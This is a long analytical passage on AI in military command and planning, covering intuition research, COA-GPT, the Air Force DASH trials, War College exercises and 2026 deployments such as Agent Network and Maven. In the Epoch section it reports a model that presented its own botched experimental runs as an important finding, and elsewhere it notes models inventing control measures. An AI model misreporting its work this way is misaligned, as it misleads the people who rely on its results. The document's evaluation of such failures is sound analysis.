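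The Army adopted most of this account. It advises commanders to watch for their own biases and for how the present situation differs from past ones, and to have the staff check an intuitive choice when time allows. An example of judgment in the manual shows how closely intuition and analysis can mix. In Vietnam in June 1966, Captain William Carpenter sensed from experience that a large enemy force was near and gathered his scattered company, which the enemy then surrounded. He reportedly called for napalm "right on top of us". Carpenter later explained privately that he had told the pilots' controller to aim at the smoke marking his own position because he had worked out that the napalm would splash forward onto the attackers.

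Klein's interviews are good evidence of how experienced people believe they decide, but weaker evidence that they decide well. People remember events as tidier than they were, and the stories they remember best tend to be those in which the hunch was right. A lieutenant who ordered a crew out of a house that turned out to be safe would have had less reason to talk about it twenty years later.

### When to trust an intuition

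Daniel Kahneman, another psychologist, came to study intuition through the failure of his own. As a young officer in the Israeli army in the 1950s, he watched groups of candidates tackle an obstacle together and judged which would make good officers. Reports from the officer school showed that his team's forecasts were almost worthless, but the team kept making them with the same confidence.

After several years of trying to find out where they disagreed, Kahneman and Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right. They set two conditions for trusting one. The environment must be regular, meaning that the available cues reliably indicate what is happening or will happen next. The person must also have had enough practice to learn those cues, with prompt and clear feedback. Anaesthetists get such feedback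 because they see the effect of a mistake within minutes, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour may never hear about it.

An environment can be both regular and uncertain. Kahneman and Klein gave poker and warfare as examples, because good moves in both reliably improve the odds of success even though they often fail. They therefore considered war regular enough for expert intuition to develop. A more likely obstacle for a senior commander is too little practice and feedback.

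A fire commander who attends two serious fires a month will attend 480 in twenty years, nearly all with a visible result within hours. No serving American general has commanded a division in battle against an enemy of equal strength. A division commander usually holds the post for about two years, and may take the headquarters through one or two large simulated battles in that time. These simulations give prompt feedback, but some of it comes from their rules. For example, officers who watched the controllers of the Millennium Challenge exercise restore a sunken fleet could have formed a false idea of the risk of losing one.

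A few cases can teach a false lesson. Suppose enemy radio silence has nothing to do with whether an attack is coming, and attacks follow half of all silences. An officer who has experienced five silences has a 19 per cent chance of having seen attacks follow at least four of them, and may come to trust a worthless sign. After fifty silences, the chance of having seen attacks follow at least 80 per cent of them is less than one in 80,000. The fire commander has enough cases to discard most bad cues, but the general may not.

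Senior officers also find it harder to learn from experience. A platoon leader can rehearse an ambush dozens of times and see at once what went wrong. The effects of a corps commander's decision to commit a reserve may take days to appear, mixed up with the effects of thousands of other people's decisions, and nobody can rerun the battle with the reserve held back. A general may have to judge only once in a career whether an enemy government will give way. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, intuition should be most reliable in junior leaders who handle similar situations repeatedly. The U.S. Army wrote in 2012 that intuitive decisions were more common at the lowest levels of command, but omitted this from the matching passage in 2019.

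Some of what generals learned as junior officers remains useful. They know how long exhausted troops take to complete a task, and they can often tell when a report is wrong. But Kahneman and Klein warned that people who are expert at one part of a job tend to feel equally sure about the parts they have never had the chance to learn. A general who is excellent at judging terrain may be just as confident when judging the enemy's cabinet, with much less reason to be.

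### Pattern recognition and human uniqueness

Pattern recognition is a poor reason for reserving command to people, because learning systems are built to do it. Kahneman and Klein noted that simple statistical formulas often beat experts where cues are weak, because formulas weight the cues more consistently than people do. But wars seldom provide any of the three things they said a formula needs: many similar cases, a reliable measure of success and fairly stable conditions.

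The shortage of real cases therefore affects both machines and generals. A general has only one career to learn from, while a machine planner can play millions of simulated battles and learn from every exercise record an army has kept. But it may learn quirks of the simulator that don't apply to real battles. People can also draw on their experience of pride and fear outside war. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about pride and fear but have felt neither, and that training may or may not be enough to predict what a cornered battalion will do.

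Software also performs the second half of Klein's process, imagining an action and adjusting it, which is close to what Groen described as simulating a move to the left or the right. The Army's argument would be stronger if it relied on leadership and responsibility, because there the difference between a person and a program does not depend on who recognizes more patterns.

### Two ways AI could strengthen delegation

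The Army delegates for much the same practical reasons as the Marine Corps, but how much it delegates depends on the operation. It recommends tight control for operations that need exact timing, such as an air assault or a river crossing, and looser control for a pursuit. Better software could shift that balance by helping either the subordinate or the superior.

Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, and Kwon, an Army major general, expect artificial intelligence to help the subordinate. They imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose commander uses drone and satellite data to identify important ground. Algorithms then suggest how to defend it, based on the terrain, the unit's readiness, doctrine and past cases, and platoon leaders refine the suggestions. Jensen and Kwon also propose extending mission command to machines. A soldier would give a swarm of drones an objective, a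 wider purpose, and any limits and preferences, and the software would return an estimate of the mission's chance of success.

This depends on the soldier and the software interpreting the same words in the same way. Officers acquire this shared understanding by studying the same battles and playing the same map exercises. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record these exercises as data so that machines can learn from them too. But a classroom exercise records what officers chose and seldom what would have resulted, so a machine could learn to imitate the school's habits. The machine would also need to pass Sherman's test by restating the purpose and stating what follows from it. Given the Marine Corps' example of the bridge, it should report that it would go to the ford if the enemy did. Researchers could test this with thousands of made-up orders before anyone gave the software control of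 a weapon.

Matei and Reed (2025) argue in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that mission command works best when abundant detail flows up from the field and short, relevant guidance flows back down. Extra information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They propose that software process the information in two stages. "Condensation" turns video, reports and other raw material into databases that link people, places and events. "Distillation" extracts what a particular commander needs. Instead of forty reports about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander would receive one message saying that the main supply route was cut and recommending another within four hours.

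In a simulation by students at the US Military Academy, decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7, a reduction of 30 per cent. That is a useful saving, but it is not evidence that junior leaders used more initiative, because they might have just accepted the software's choice sooner.

Matei and Reed's proposal also conflicts with Army doctrine more than they acknowledge. The U.S. Army holds that decentralized execution requires sharing information at the lowest possible level, because subordinates need it to act sensibly when the plan fails. Filtering spares them a flood of reports, but it gives whoever sets the filter some control over which choices they can see. A battalion commander who reads only about the supply route will not notice that one of the forty bridges was the enemy's way out. Letting subordinates open the full reports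 on request would reduce the problem, but only if they suspected that something was missing. Matei and Reed want the Army to revise its manual to cover these flows of information, and to do so it would have to reconsider its guidance on sharing information at the lowest level.

### How AI could centralize command

Theo Lipsky, an Army captain who teaches at West Point, makes the opposite case in *Tolstoy's Complaint*, an essay for the academy's Modern War Institute. Leo Tolstoy served as an artillery officer at Sevastopol in the Crimean War and came to believe that generals mostly imagine the control they claim to have. In his novels, battles depend on countless small causes that no headquarters can see. Lipsky thinks an AI system that gathered all those causes together would recreate the generals' delusion of control, even though it might seem to answer Tolstoy's objection.

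Lipsky mainly argues that an army can centralize command even if no general gives more orders. If commanders at every level consult the same model, something like one mind advises them all, and the Army loses the "subordinate ingenuity" that mission command exists to use. He worries that identical copies would make identical mistakes, and also that some good ideas would never occur to anyone. A model that always recommends the sound, standard plan could make a hundred captains competent, but none of them would try anything unexpected.

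The objection is strong, but it depends on how an army uses the model. Two captains who give the same model reports from different hills will get different advice. An army could also use several models, or ask one model for sharply different plans. Researchers could test the objection by comparing how much plans vary among a hundred officers working alone and among a hundred who had used the model.

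Lipsky also argues that models find patterns that aren't there, present them with too much confidence and cope badly with the unfamiliar, though he grants that young officers do the same. His evidence comes from earlier systems, and current ones handle unfamiliar problems much better, which weakens this argument. His point about how people respond to machines has dated less. A lieutenant might distrust a captain's hunch but accept a machine's because it looks like dispassionate calculation, and so ignore what a nearby sergeant can see. A more accurate machine could make this worse, since it would give the lieutenant fewer reasons to check.

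Other officers worry about superiors who watch too closely. The U.S. Army treats the effect of AI on trust and initiative as an open research question and lists officers' papers that bear on it. In one of them, Major Salvatore Corrado describes how trust can erode when a senior commander sees live data from the front, notices a subordinate doing something slightly unexpected and steps in. After a few such interventions, the subordinate stops deciding and waits. Captain Stephanie Albanese warns that senior commanders may find little reason to delegate if every level sees the same picture. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald concludes nearly the opposite, that a shared picture lets subordinates act independently because they know what everyone else is doing.

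A simple model shows when each of them would be right. Suppose subordinates who are used to deciding for themselves choose well 80 per cent of the time. A headquarters with a machine planner chooses well 85 per cent of the time while its radio links work. When the links fail, subordinates used to waiting for instructions choose well only 60 per cent of the time. If the links work for a fraction *u* of the time, central control succeeds at a rate of 0.85*u* + 0.60(1 − *u*), which exceeds 80 per cent only when *u* is above 0.8.

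A better machine at headquarters makes central control more attractive. If it raises the headquarters' rate to 95 per cent, central control is better when the links work more than about 57 per cent of the time. If subordinates also have their own copy, which needs no link and raises their rate from 80 to 90 per cent, that threshold rises to about 86 per cent. Where an army puts the machine therefore matters as much as how good it is. The model leaves out Lipsky's worry about uniform plans, which would count against giving everyone the same copy.

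Much of the argument depends on the figure of 60 per cent, which neither side has measured. Moltke thought that interference destroyed subordinates' effectiveness, and Corrado's account suggests the same, but neither shows by how much or how quickly. Lipsky suggests a form of training that could help to find out. Between the world wars, George Marshall and Joseph Stilwell gave students at the US Infantry School bad maps and sent them into the field. Lipsky would give officers models that sometimes invent things, and grade the officers on whether they notice. Trainers could also switch the models off after several weeks and compare those officers' decisions with those of officers who had never used one.

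## Language models tested against human staffs, 2024 to 2025

An army needs to decide where to put a machine planner only if the planner is good enough to consult. CADET could only work out the details of an idea that an officer supplied. Language models can also supply the idea, and in 2024 researchers began comparing the models' plans with people's.

### How COA-GPT drafts a plan

COA-GPT, the experimental planner that Gallitelli examined, is a general-purpose language model with a set of military instructions. Goecks and Waytowich built it at the Army Research Laboratory from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one that accepted only text and one that also accepted an image of the map (*COA-GPT*, 2024). They put the information it needed in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and did not train the model further. This method is called in-context learning.

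The prompt gave the model the role of a commander's assistant and included three short paragraphs of doctrine, which listed four offensive tasks, three defensive tasks, and forms of maneuver such as envelopment and frontal attack. The model had to give every friendly unit an order and explain how each plan met the Army's usual tests for a course of action.

The user then supplied the mission, the terrain and the forces. In the trial, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The terrain description was a few sentences long and gave each bridge's name and coordinates. A list gave the type and exact position of every unit, including the enemy's. The planner therefore started with nearly all the information that Clausewitz expected a commander to lack.

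Within seconds, the model produced a name for the plan, a short description and one command for each unit. Each command was either to move to a point, fighting whatever the unit met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Other software drew the plan as arrows on a map for a person to read.

That person could then comment in ordinary language, and the model would rewrite the plan. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments for every plan to treat them all alike. The first was to attack the enemy's aviation with both aviation units. The second was to send only the scout to the northern bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, each heading for one of the enemy's artillery units. These comments are tactical ideas, so part of any improvement that followed is due to the person who thought of them.

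### How the simulation scored the plans

Goecks and Waytowich ran the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge.

A plan that gets all 16 units across and destroys all 17 enemy units but loses 10 of its own scores 160 + 170 − 100, or 230. A more careful plan that gets 12 units across, destroys 12 enemy units and loses one scores 120 + 120 − 10, which is also 230. Few commanders would think these results equally good. The four rules also give no points for reaching the objective, although the mission was to seize it.

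Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and each plan went through ten simulated battles. The game varies little when the same plan runs twice, so the effective sample for each version is closer to five than to 50. Even without human comments, the text version scored higher on average than earlier learning programs, one of which had needed 112,000 practice battles. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score.

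The expert could change orders throughout the battle with a mouse and keyboard, whereas COA-GPT gave each unit only one order, at the start. The expert's large advantage makes the small gap more impressive. The single-order limit may also explain why COA-GPT lost more units than its rivals. The expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most.

The enemy was much weaker than a real one. The game's standard software moved it to fixed positions guarding three of the crossings, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Clausewitz's objection that the enemy reacts therefore applies fully to this trial. Goecks and Waytowich listed a more realistic opponent as future work.

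COA-GPT is still a research project. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) announced the system's use in a large Army experiment in California in July, where leaders could direct it by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory aims to cut planning time from hours or days to seconds, but the announcement gives no results.

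### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force compared machines with serving personnel in three trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers from several companies and an Air Force unit built planning tools, and military operators worked on invented, unclassified problems with and without the tools.

The figures below come from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account of the third trial.

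| Trial | Task | People alone | With machines, or machines alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring | Problems such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | The baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, summer | Matching a weapon to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, autumn | Plans combining several kinds of forces | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

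In DASH 1, American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario by hand and then a similar one with the tools. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported the same order. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster in a few days, but the experiment could have controlled for it by having half the participants start with the tools, as one of the two groups did in the CADET experiment at Fort Leavenworth. The Air Force said the machines' errors were on par with human errors.

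DASH 2 was a narrower test of choosing which available weapon should destroy a given target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's. The developers had only two weeks to work on the tools. The article also reports that changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 per cent to more than 90.

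Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70 per cent are valid, 90 of the 300 are not, and a person who spends 30 seconds checking each one needs two and a half hours per problem. A commander is better off with three good options than with 300 unsorted ones, so generating this many is useful only if software can also rank them and discard the bad ones.

Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, who represented his service on the team running the trials, told The War Zone that not all of the machine's options were viable. In his example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can block the sensor's view. A programmer can quickly add a rule about cloud, but it is harder to know which other rules are missing, because experienced operators apply many that nobody has written down.

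### What the 97 per cent measured

The third trial required a course of action, not just a choice of weapon. A bomber might approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, jamming and intelligence, and a course of action had to fit these together. The problems ranged from an ordinary airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship as it drifted. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said the best machine's options were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid.

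Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) defines "viable" or describes how the graders judged it. Ohlund said the tools considered factors including risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. A viable option was therefore probably one that the available forces could carry out and that made tactical sense, which is close to the Army's test of feasibility. Such an option would not necessarily beat an enemy, and neither account mentions an opponent trying to defeat the plans.

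The comparison also sets the best machine against typical people. Picking the best tool after the test overstates its quality, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each offers 30 options, and on average 80 per cent of the options are viable. By chance alone, the best of the seven would score about 90 per cent. Luck of that size is far too small to explain a gap of 49 points. But the tools may have differed a great deal in quality, and the published figures don't include their average. The best score is useful to a buyer who can choose that tool, but judging whether machines in general plan better than people requires the tools' average score, or the score of the best human team.

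Henley gives 19 minutes as the usual time for "generating courses of action" but doesn't state whether that means one option or a set. In DASH 2, the 16 minutes covered a set of three, so a set seems more likely here too. If people produced three options in 19 minutes and 48 per cent were viable, they found a viable one about every 13 minutes. If the time was for a single option, they found one about every 40 minutes. The machine is much faster in either case. Ohlund's other figure, that machines were up to 90 per cent faster, implies a slightly smaller advantage, since a tenth of 19 minutes is nearly two minutes.

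Those times leave out preparation. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the winning company had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages for its software. The time recorded for CADET also left out preparation. Preparation matters less if the same data can be used for hundreds of later problems, as they might be in a long campaign, and more if the facts change every night and someone has to clean the data again by morning.

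The people worked under several handicaps, only some of which would exist in war. The organizers deliberately put them under stress and gave them an hour for problems outside their usual training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified imitations of their normal systems. Many forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while, as Ohlund put it, "The computer does not forget." A real headquarters is also tired, hurried and short of specialists, so a machine that copes better with those conditions has an advantage. The trial is weaker evidence of how it would compare with an experienced team working on a familiar problem.

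The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused the infrared mistake in DASH 2. People added weather by announcing, for example, that an airfield had closed, so the 97 per cent is not evidence that the tools had learned to cope with cloud. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, was sceptical at first and came to trust the tools, but she described some of their output as "about 80% solutions", so a viable option could still need an officer to finish it.

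Ohlund judged that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and the Air Force counts producing options as only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. DASH 3 is still strong evidence against one version of the claim about ability, because software with well-prepared data found workable options faster than stressed people with mixed experience, and more of its options worked. The trial did not test whether the software could judge which option a commander ought to want.

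### Two exercises at the Army War College

The most detailed case against relying on language models comes from exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two of them, in which officers used GPT-4o through Donovan, a Scale AI product.

On 18 July, officers on a course for the staffs of theater armies, the headquarters that run Army forces across a region, played a war game set in the Pacific. The organizers had discouraged one team from using the model at first because of problems in earlier experiments. Once the team had permission, it immediately asked the model for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, and even then one replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

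That remark is a clear example of automation bias. It is less clear that the machine made the team's thinking worse than a person would have. People also become attached to the first plan they hear when a confident colonel proposes it. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report on a team that received the same flawed plan from a human officer, which would have separated the effect of the machine from the effect of hearing a plan first.

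In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. The lead facilitator then observed that students had stopped mentioning Taiwan in this exercise since the subject had dropped out of the news. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or the model's responses.

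### Whether models can reason about the unprecedented

Wilcox and Metcalf draw a large conclusion from the missing island. They distinguish inductive reasoning, which predicts from earlier cases, from abductive reasoning. Philosophers usually define abduction as proposing an explanation for something surprising, as when a patrol leader finds the far bank of a river deserted and considers whether the enemy has retreated, moved to another crossing or set a trap. Wilcox and Metcalf use the word more broadly, to mean reaching a decision about a problem that has no precedent.

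They argue that command requires abduction because wars keep producing new situations. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them. Language models learn from existing text, so on this view they can only repeat its patterns and cannot produce new insights, however they are prompted.

Taiwan is a poor example of the unprecedented. It is among the most discussed possible causes of a war between the United States and China, and the model's training data, a large part of the internet, certainly covered it. The model failed to connect a familiar subject with the case in front of it, which is a real fault in an adviser but a different one from being unable to handle something new. The students made the same omission, and nobody concludes that they are incapable of abduction. The facilitator, who had watched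 earlier classes, noticed the omission by comparing them with this one, a successful use of induction from past cases.

The point about Freedman also applies to people. If command decisions have no pattern, generals can't learn much from experience, and their intuitions don't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trust. If experience does help generals, past cases must contain something to learn, and a machine may be able to learn some of it too.

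Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal and that the technology has already moved on. Language models learn from existing text, but they are plainly not confined to what it contains. They have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, for which there were no proofs to copy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules by trial and error. The model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that the model had become better at exploring unfamiliar environments and more efficient at learning how.

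The best reply is that, unlike a proof, most of a war plan can't be checked until the war is fought. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts and a proof checker tests each one, there is about a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, and the checker will identify it. A staff that asks the same model for 5,000 plans of the same quality has no checker, so it has to pick one, and a random pick will be right one time in a thousand. Results in mathematics therefore show that models can produce something new, but not how often a model's first answer to an unfamiliar problem is any good. The ARC games have a similar advantage, since a player sees the result of each action at once.

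Software can check part of a war plan much as it would check a proof, including whether the fuel will last, whether the bridge can carry the tanks and whether two columns need the same road at the same hour. Wilcox and Metcalf reported that models in an earlier War College experiment were unreliable at calculation and at reasoning about geography, but a planner can pass that work to ordinary programs. Such a program would have caught the flaw in the Pacific plan if someone had entered the resource limits. No program can check a guess about what the enemy will do. Human planners face the same limit and produce far fewer plans to choose from.

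Wilcox and Metcalf also doubt that models can overcome the limits of their training data by practising in simulations, because a model will learn the wrong lessons from a simulation built on bad data. The objection is sound, since a model can learn a simulator's quirks as easily as anything true about war.

### Judgment in ordinary office work

Tests on civilian work give a better idea of where models' judgment fails in 2026 than an exercise with GPT-4o does. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its own office and graded the results as it would an employee's. The first round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

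*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

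This is a more worrying sign for military planning than the omission of Taiwan. If a fifth of a brigade's patrols send no reports because their radios have the wrong settings, a planner that treats their silence as evidence that no enemy is there will send the main attack through their area. An experienced officer would probably ask first whether the radios worked, though officers have also made this mistake.

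Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. Even the two models that top Epoch's index of general ability fell short, so a high general ranking doesn't guarantee that a model is fit for a headquarters' own work.

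Epoch's tasks aren't military, and its standard is demanding. Models are also improving quickly. Epoch removed one chart-making task from the first round because a model could already do it acceptably most of the time. Mantell and Stewart also reported that the best models had struggled with Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which chance plays a large part, but six months later were winning more than 90 per cent of games at the basic level. In that game, as in the StarCraft trial, opponents follow fixed rules.

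The remaining mistakes are also changing in kind. Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the newest models are expert at many things and well behind people at others, but that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main reason they fall behind. This is good for accuracy but may make supervision harder, because a staff officer can spot a unit that doesn't exist more easily than a plan that solves the wrong problem.

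### A brigade that kept the machine out of one step

The most informative brigade-level trial of 2026 took place in April at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting brigades train against a resident opposing force. The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models in almost every part of its planning except developing courses of action.

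Three captains on the brigade's staff described the work for the Modern War Institute. In one case, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, the staff had a first draft of the order in the correct format. The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours, and still left two-thirds of the time for subordinate units.

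The models made serious mistakes, which the section chiefs caught because they checked everything. The models got the names of units wrong, reversed the lines that mark stages of an advance, invented control measures that weren't in the division's order, and miscalculated march times by 30 to 60 minutes. In the river-crossing example, an hour's delay would leave 100 fewer vehicles across each bridge when the enemy's tanks arrived.

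The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, and the captains give different reasons for keeping the models out of course of action development. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) quotes Bell as saying that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", which is a claim about ability. The captains' reason is closer to the claim about authority. They called keeping the models out the correct doctrinal relationship, because course of action development is where a headquarters decides what matters most and what to risk. They also considered this the most important finding of the exercise, but their plans officer never asked a model for a course of action, so the exercise didn't test how well a model could develop one.

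Bell's brigade had worked with the models for a year, so he may have seen them fail at this earlier. Some of the DASH 3 tools did handle routes, but mostly for moving aircraft, not for hiding a company behind a ridge. Bell was willing to let AI test courses of action that people had drawn up. The executive officer similarly had a model generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. A model used this way might have generated a question about Taiwan for the War College students.

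Bell told Breaking Defense that in the field the brigade's battalions had their defences ready 72 hours ahead of time, and that the defence held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots. The brigade faced a live opponent, which none of the other trials clearly had. But no similar brigade fought the same battle without the models, and humans made the plan that held. The exercise is therefore better evidence that software can give subordinates more time, as a headquarters should under mission command, than evidence about whether humans or models plan better. The captains also warned that their tools had worked on an unclassified network that nobody was jamming.

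### What a fair test would need

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a current model and an experienced brigade staff planned the same operation and then each fought it against an opponent free to choose its own moves. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls for common evaluations of tools that develop courses of action, and for people to try to break those tools. The company sells such a tool and would benefit from a good result, so someone else should run the tests.

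A fair trial would compare several staffs working alone, the same staffs working with a machine planner, and the planner with a single officer to check its output. Half the staffs would start with the software and half without it. Everyone would get the same information, and the organizers would count the hours each side spent preparing it. The staffs with a planner should also be free to reorganize. War on the Rocks, drawing on experiments at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, warns that planning teams designed before language models existed may give them only a marginal role.

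The opponent would have to be a person who wanted to win, could lie, and knew that software might be reading the reports. Controllers would have to let a surprise stand, which they did not do in Millennium Challenge. If the machine's side really wins 60 per cent of the time, organizers need about 200 battles to have a good chance of telling this from an even contest. If it wins 80 per cent, they need about 20. The brigade at Fort Polk fought for ten days, and 200 battles of that length would take more than five years, so most of the trial would have to be in simulation, with people commanding the enemy. Software could fill some supporting roles. Small Wars Journal describes an exercise in which a model played the higher headquarters and sent daily updates for three divisions.

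Organizers can learn more from each battle by scoring forecasts as well as victories. Before the fighting starts, each planner gives the probability that, for example, the enemy's tank reserve will move to the river within four hours. The score is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the reserve stays put, a planner who said 90 per cent scores 0.81 and one who said 60 per cent scores 0.36. Scores on a hundred such questions would reveal a good deal about who understands the enemy, even when luck decided the battles. They would also provide some of the checking that war plans otherwise lack.

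The same trial could test the War College's anecdotes experimentally. Organizers could leave an important consideration out of every document, as happened with Taiwan, and count how many staffs and models raised it. They could also give different teams the same flawed plan, tell some that it came from a machine and others that it came from a colonel, and time how long each team took to abandon it.

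The trial should also include a change of purpose. Halfway through planning, the division commander would announce that the crossing now matters only if it draws the enemy's reserve away from somewhere else. A planner that still tried to get as many vehicles as possible over the river would fail, even if its options were viable. New models appear every few months, so the organizers should keep the scenarios secret and save the human results. They could then test each new model on the same battles without reassembling the staffs.

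## What armed forces fielded and wrote in 2026

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 without waiting for such a trial (Department of War, 2026). In a memorandum setting out the strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The newest commercial models were to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Each service chief had to name someone to develop AI alongside ways of fighting, and exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose funding. A new board could waive any requirement not in statute. Hegseth judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not fully do what people intend.

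Hegseth also told the department to redesign its procedures as if current AI had existed when they were first written. Read literally, that includes the seven-step military decision-making process. He mentions planning, tactics and operational concepts in the memorandum but never uses the word "doctrine". He evidently thought he could change how staffs plan without first revising the manuals that describe command as an art.

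### Agent Network, GenAI.mil and NATO's Maven

Agent Network is one of the strategy's seven leading projects. The Department of War unveiled it on 25 June, Perez reported for the news site MeriTalk. It consists of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. According to the department's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Perez writes that they will also recommend courses of action, which makes Agent Network a machine planner. The department states that the software does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision.

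The release is good evidence of what the department intends, but it gives no error rates or results, and much of it is in the future tense. Hegseth had demanded a first demonstration from each project within six months, and the announcement came two weeks before that deadline.

The promise that commanders will decide also does not address how the options reach them. Whoever decides how to rank the options has some control over which ones the commander sees, as with the filters that Matei and Reed proposed. A human staff discards options too, but the commander can ask the responsible officer why. The department has not explained how Agent Network ranks or discards options.

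GenAI.mil reaches far more people and does more ordinary work. The site opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reported the addition of military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. The models draft and analyze text for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and the user decides what to do with the result. The department counted more than 1.3 million users in five months, according to CDO Magazine, which is over 40 per cent of the three million people Hegseth wanted to reach. The count doesn't measure how many of them used the site for planning or returned after the first week.

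Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work only, after months of security testing. A staff can therefore use it to draft an exercise order or summarize a regulation, but not to write a classified war plan.

NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System, map-based software that Palantir built for the Pentagon. NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* gives the same date. The system connects the command systems of NATO's headquarters, works with several companies' AI models, and is cleared to run on the alliance's classified network.

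The only use NATO describes in any detail is in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where the software automated the script of events and the opposing force's responses. This saves work for exercise staff but may train officers to beat the program's usual responses. NATO didn't say in its announcement which decisions officers keep. Although the technical milestone is well established, its effect on planning is not. Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes in March, when Maven was already installed at two headquarters and due at his own, that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

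### Maven over Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February, was a much harder test. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how the Pentagon's version works. The software combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition programs draw a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst checks the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or missiles within reach. The user compares them by time, distance and fuel, and can order the strike from the same screen.

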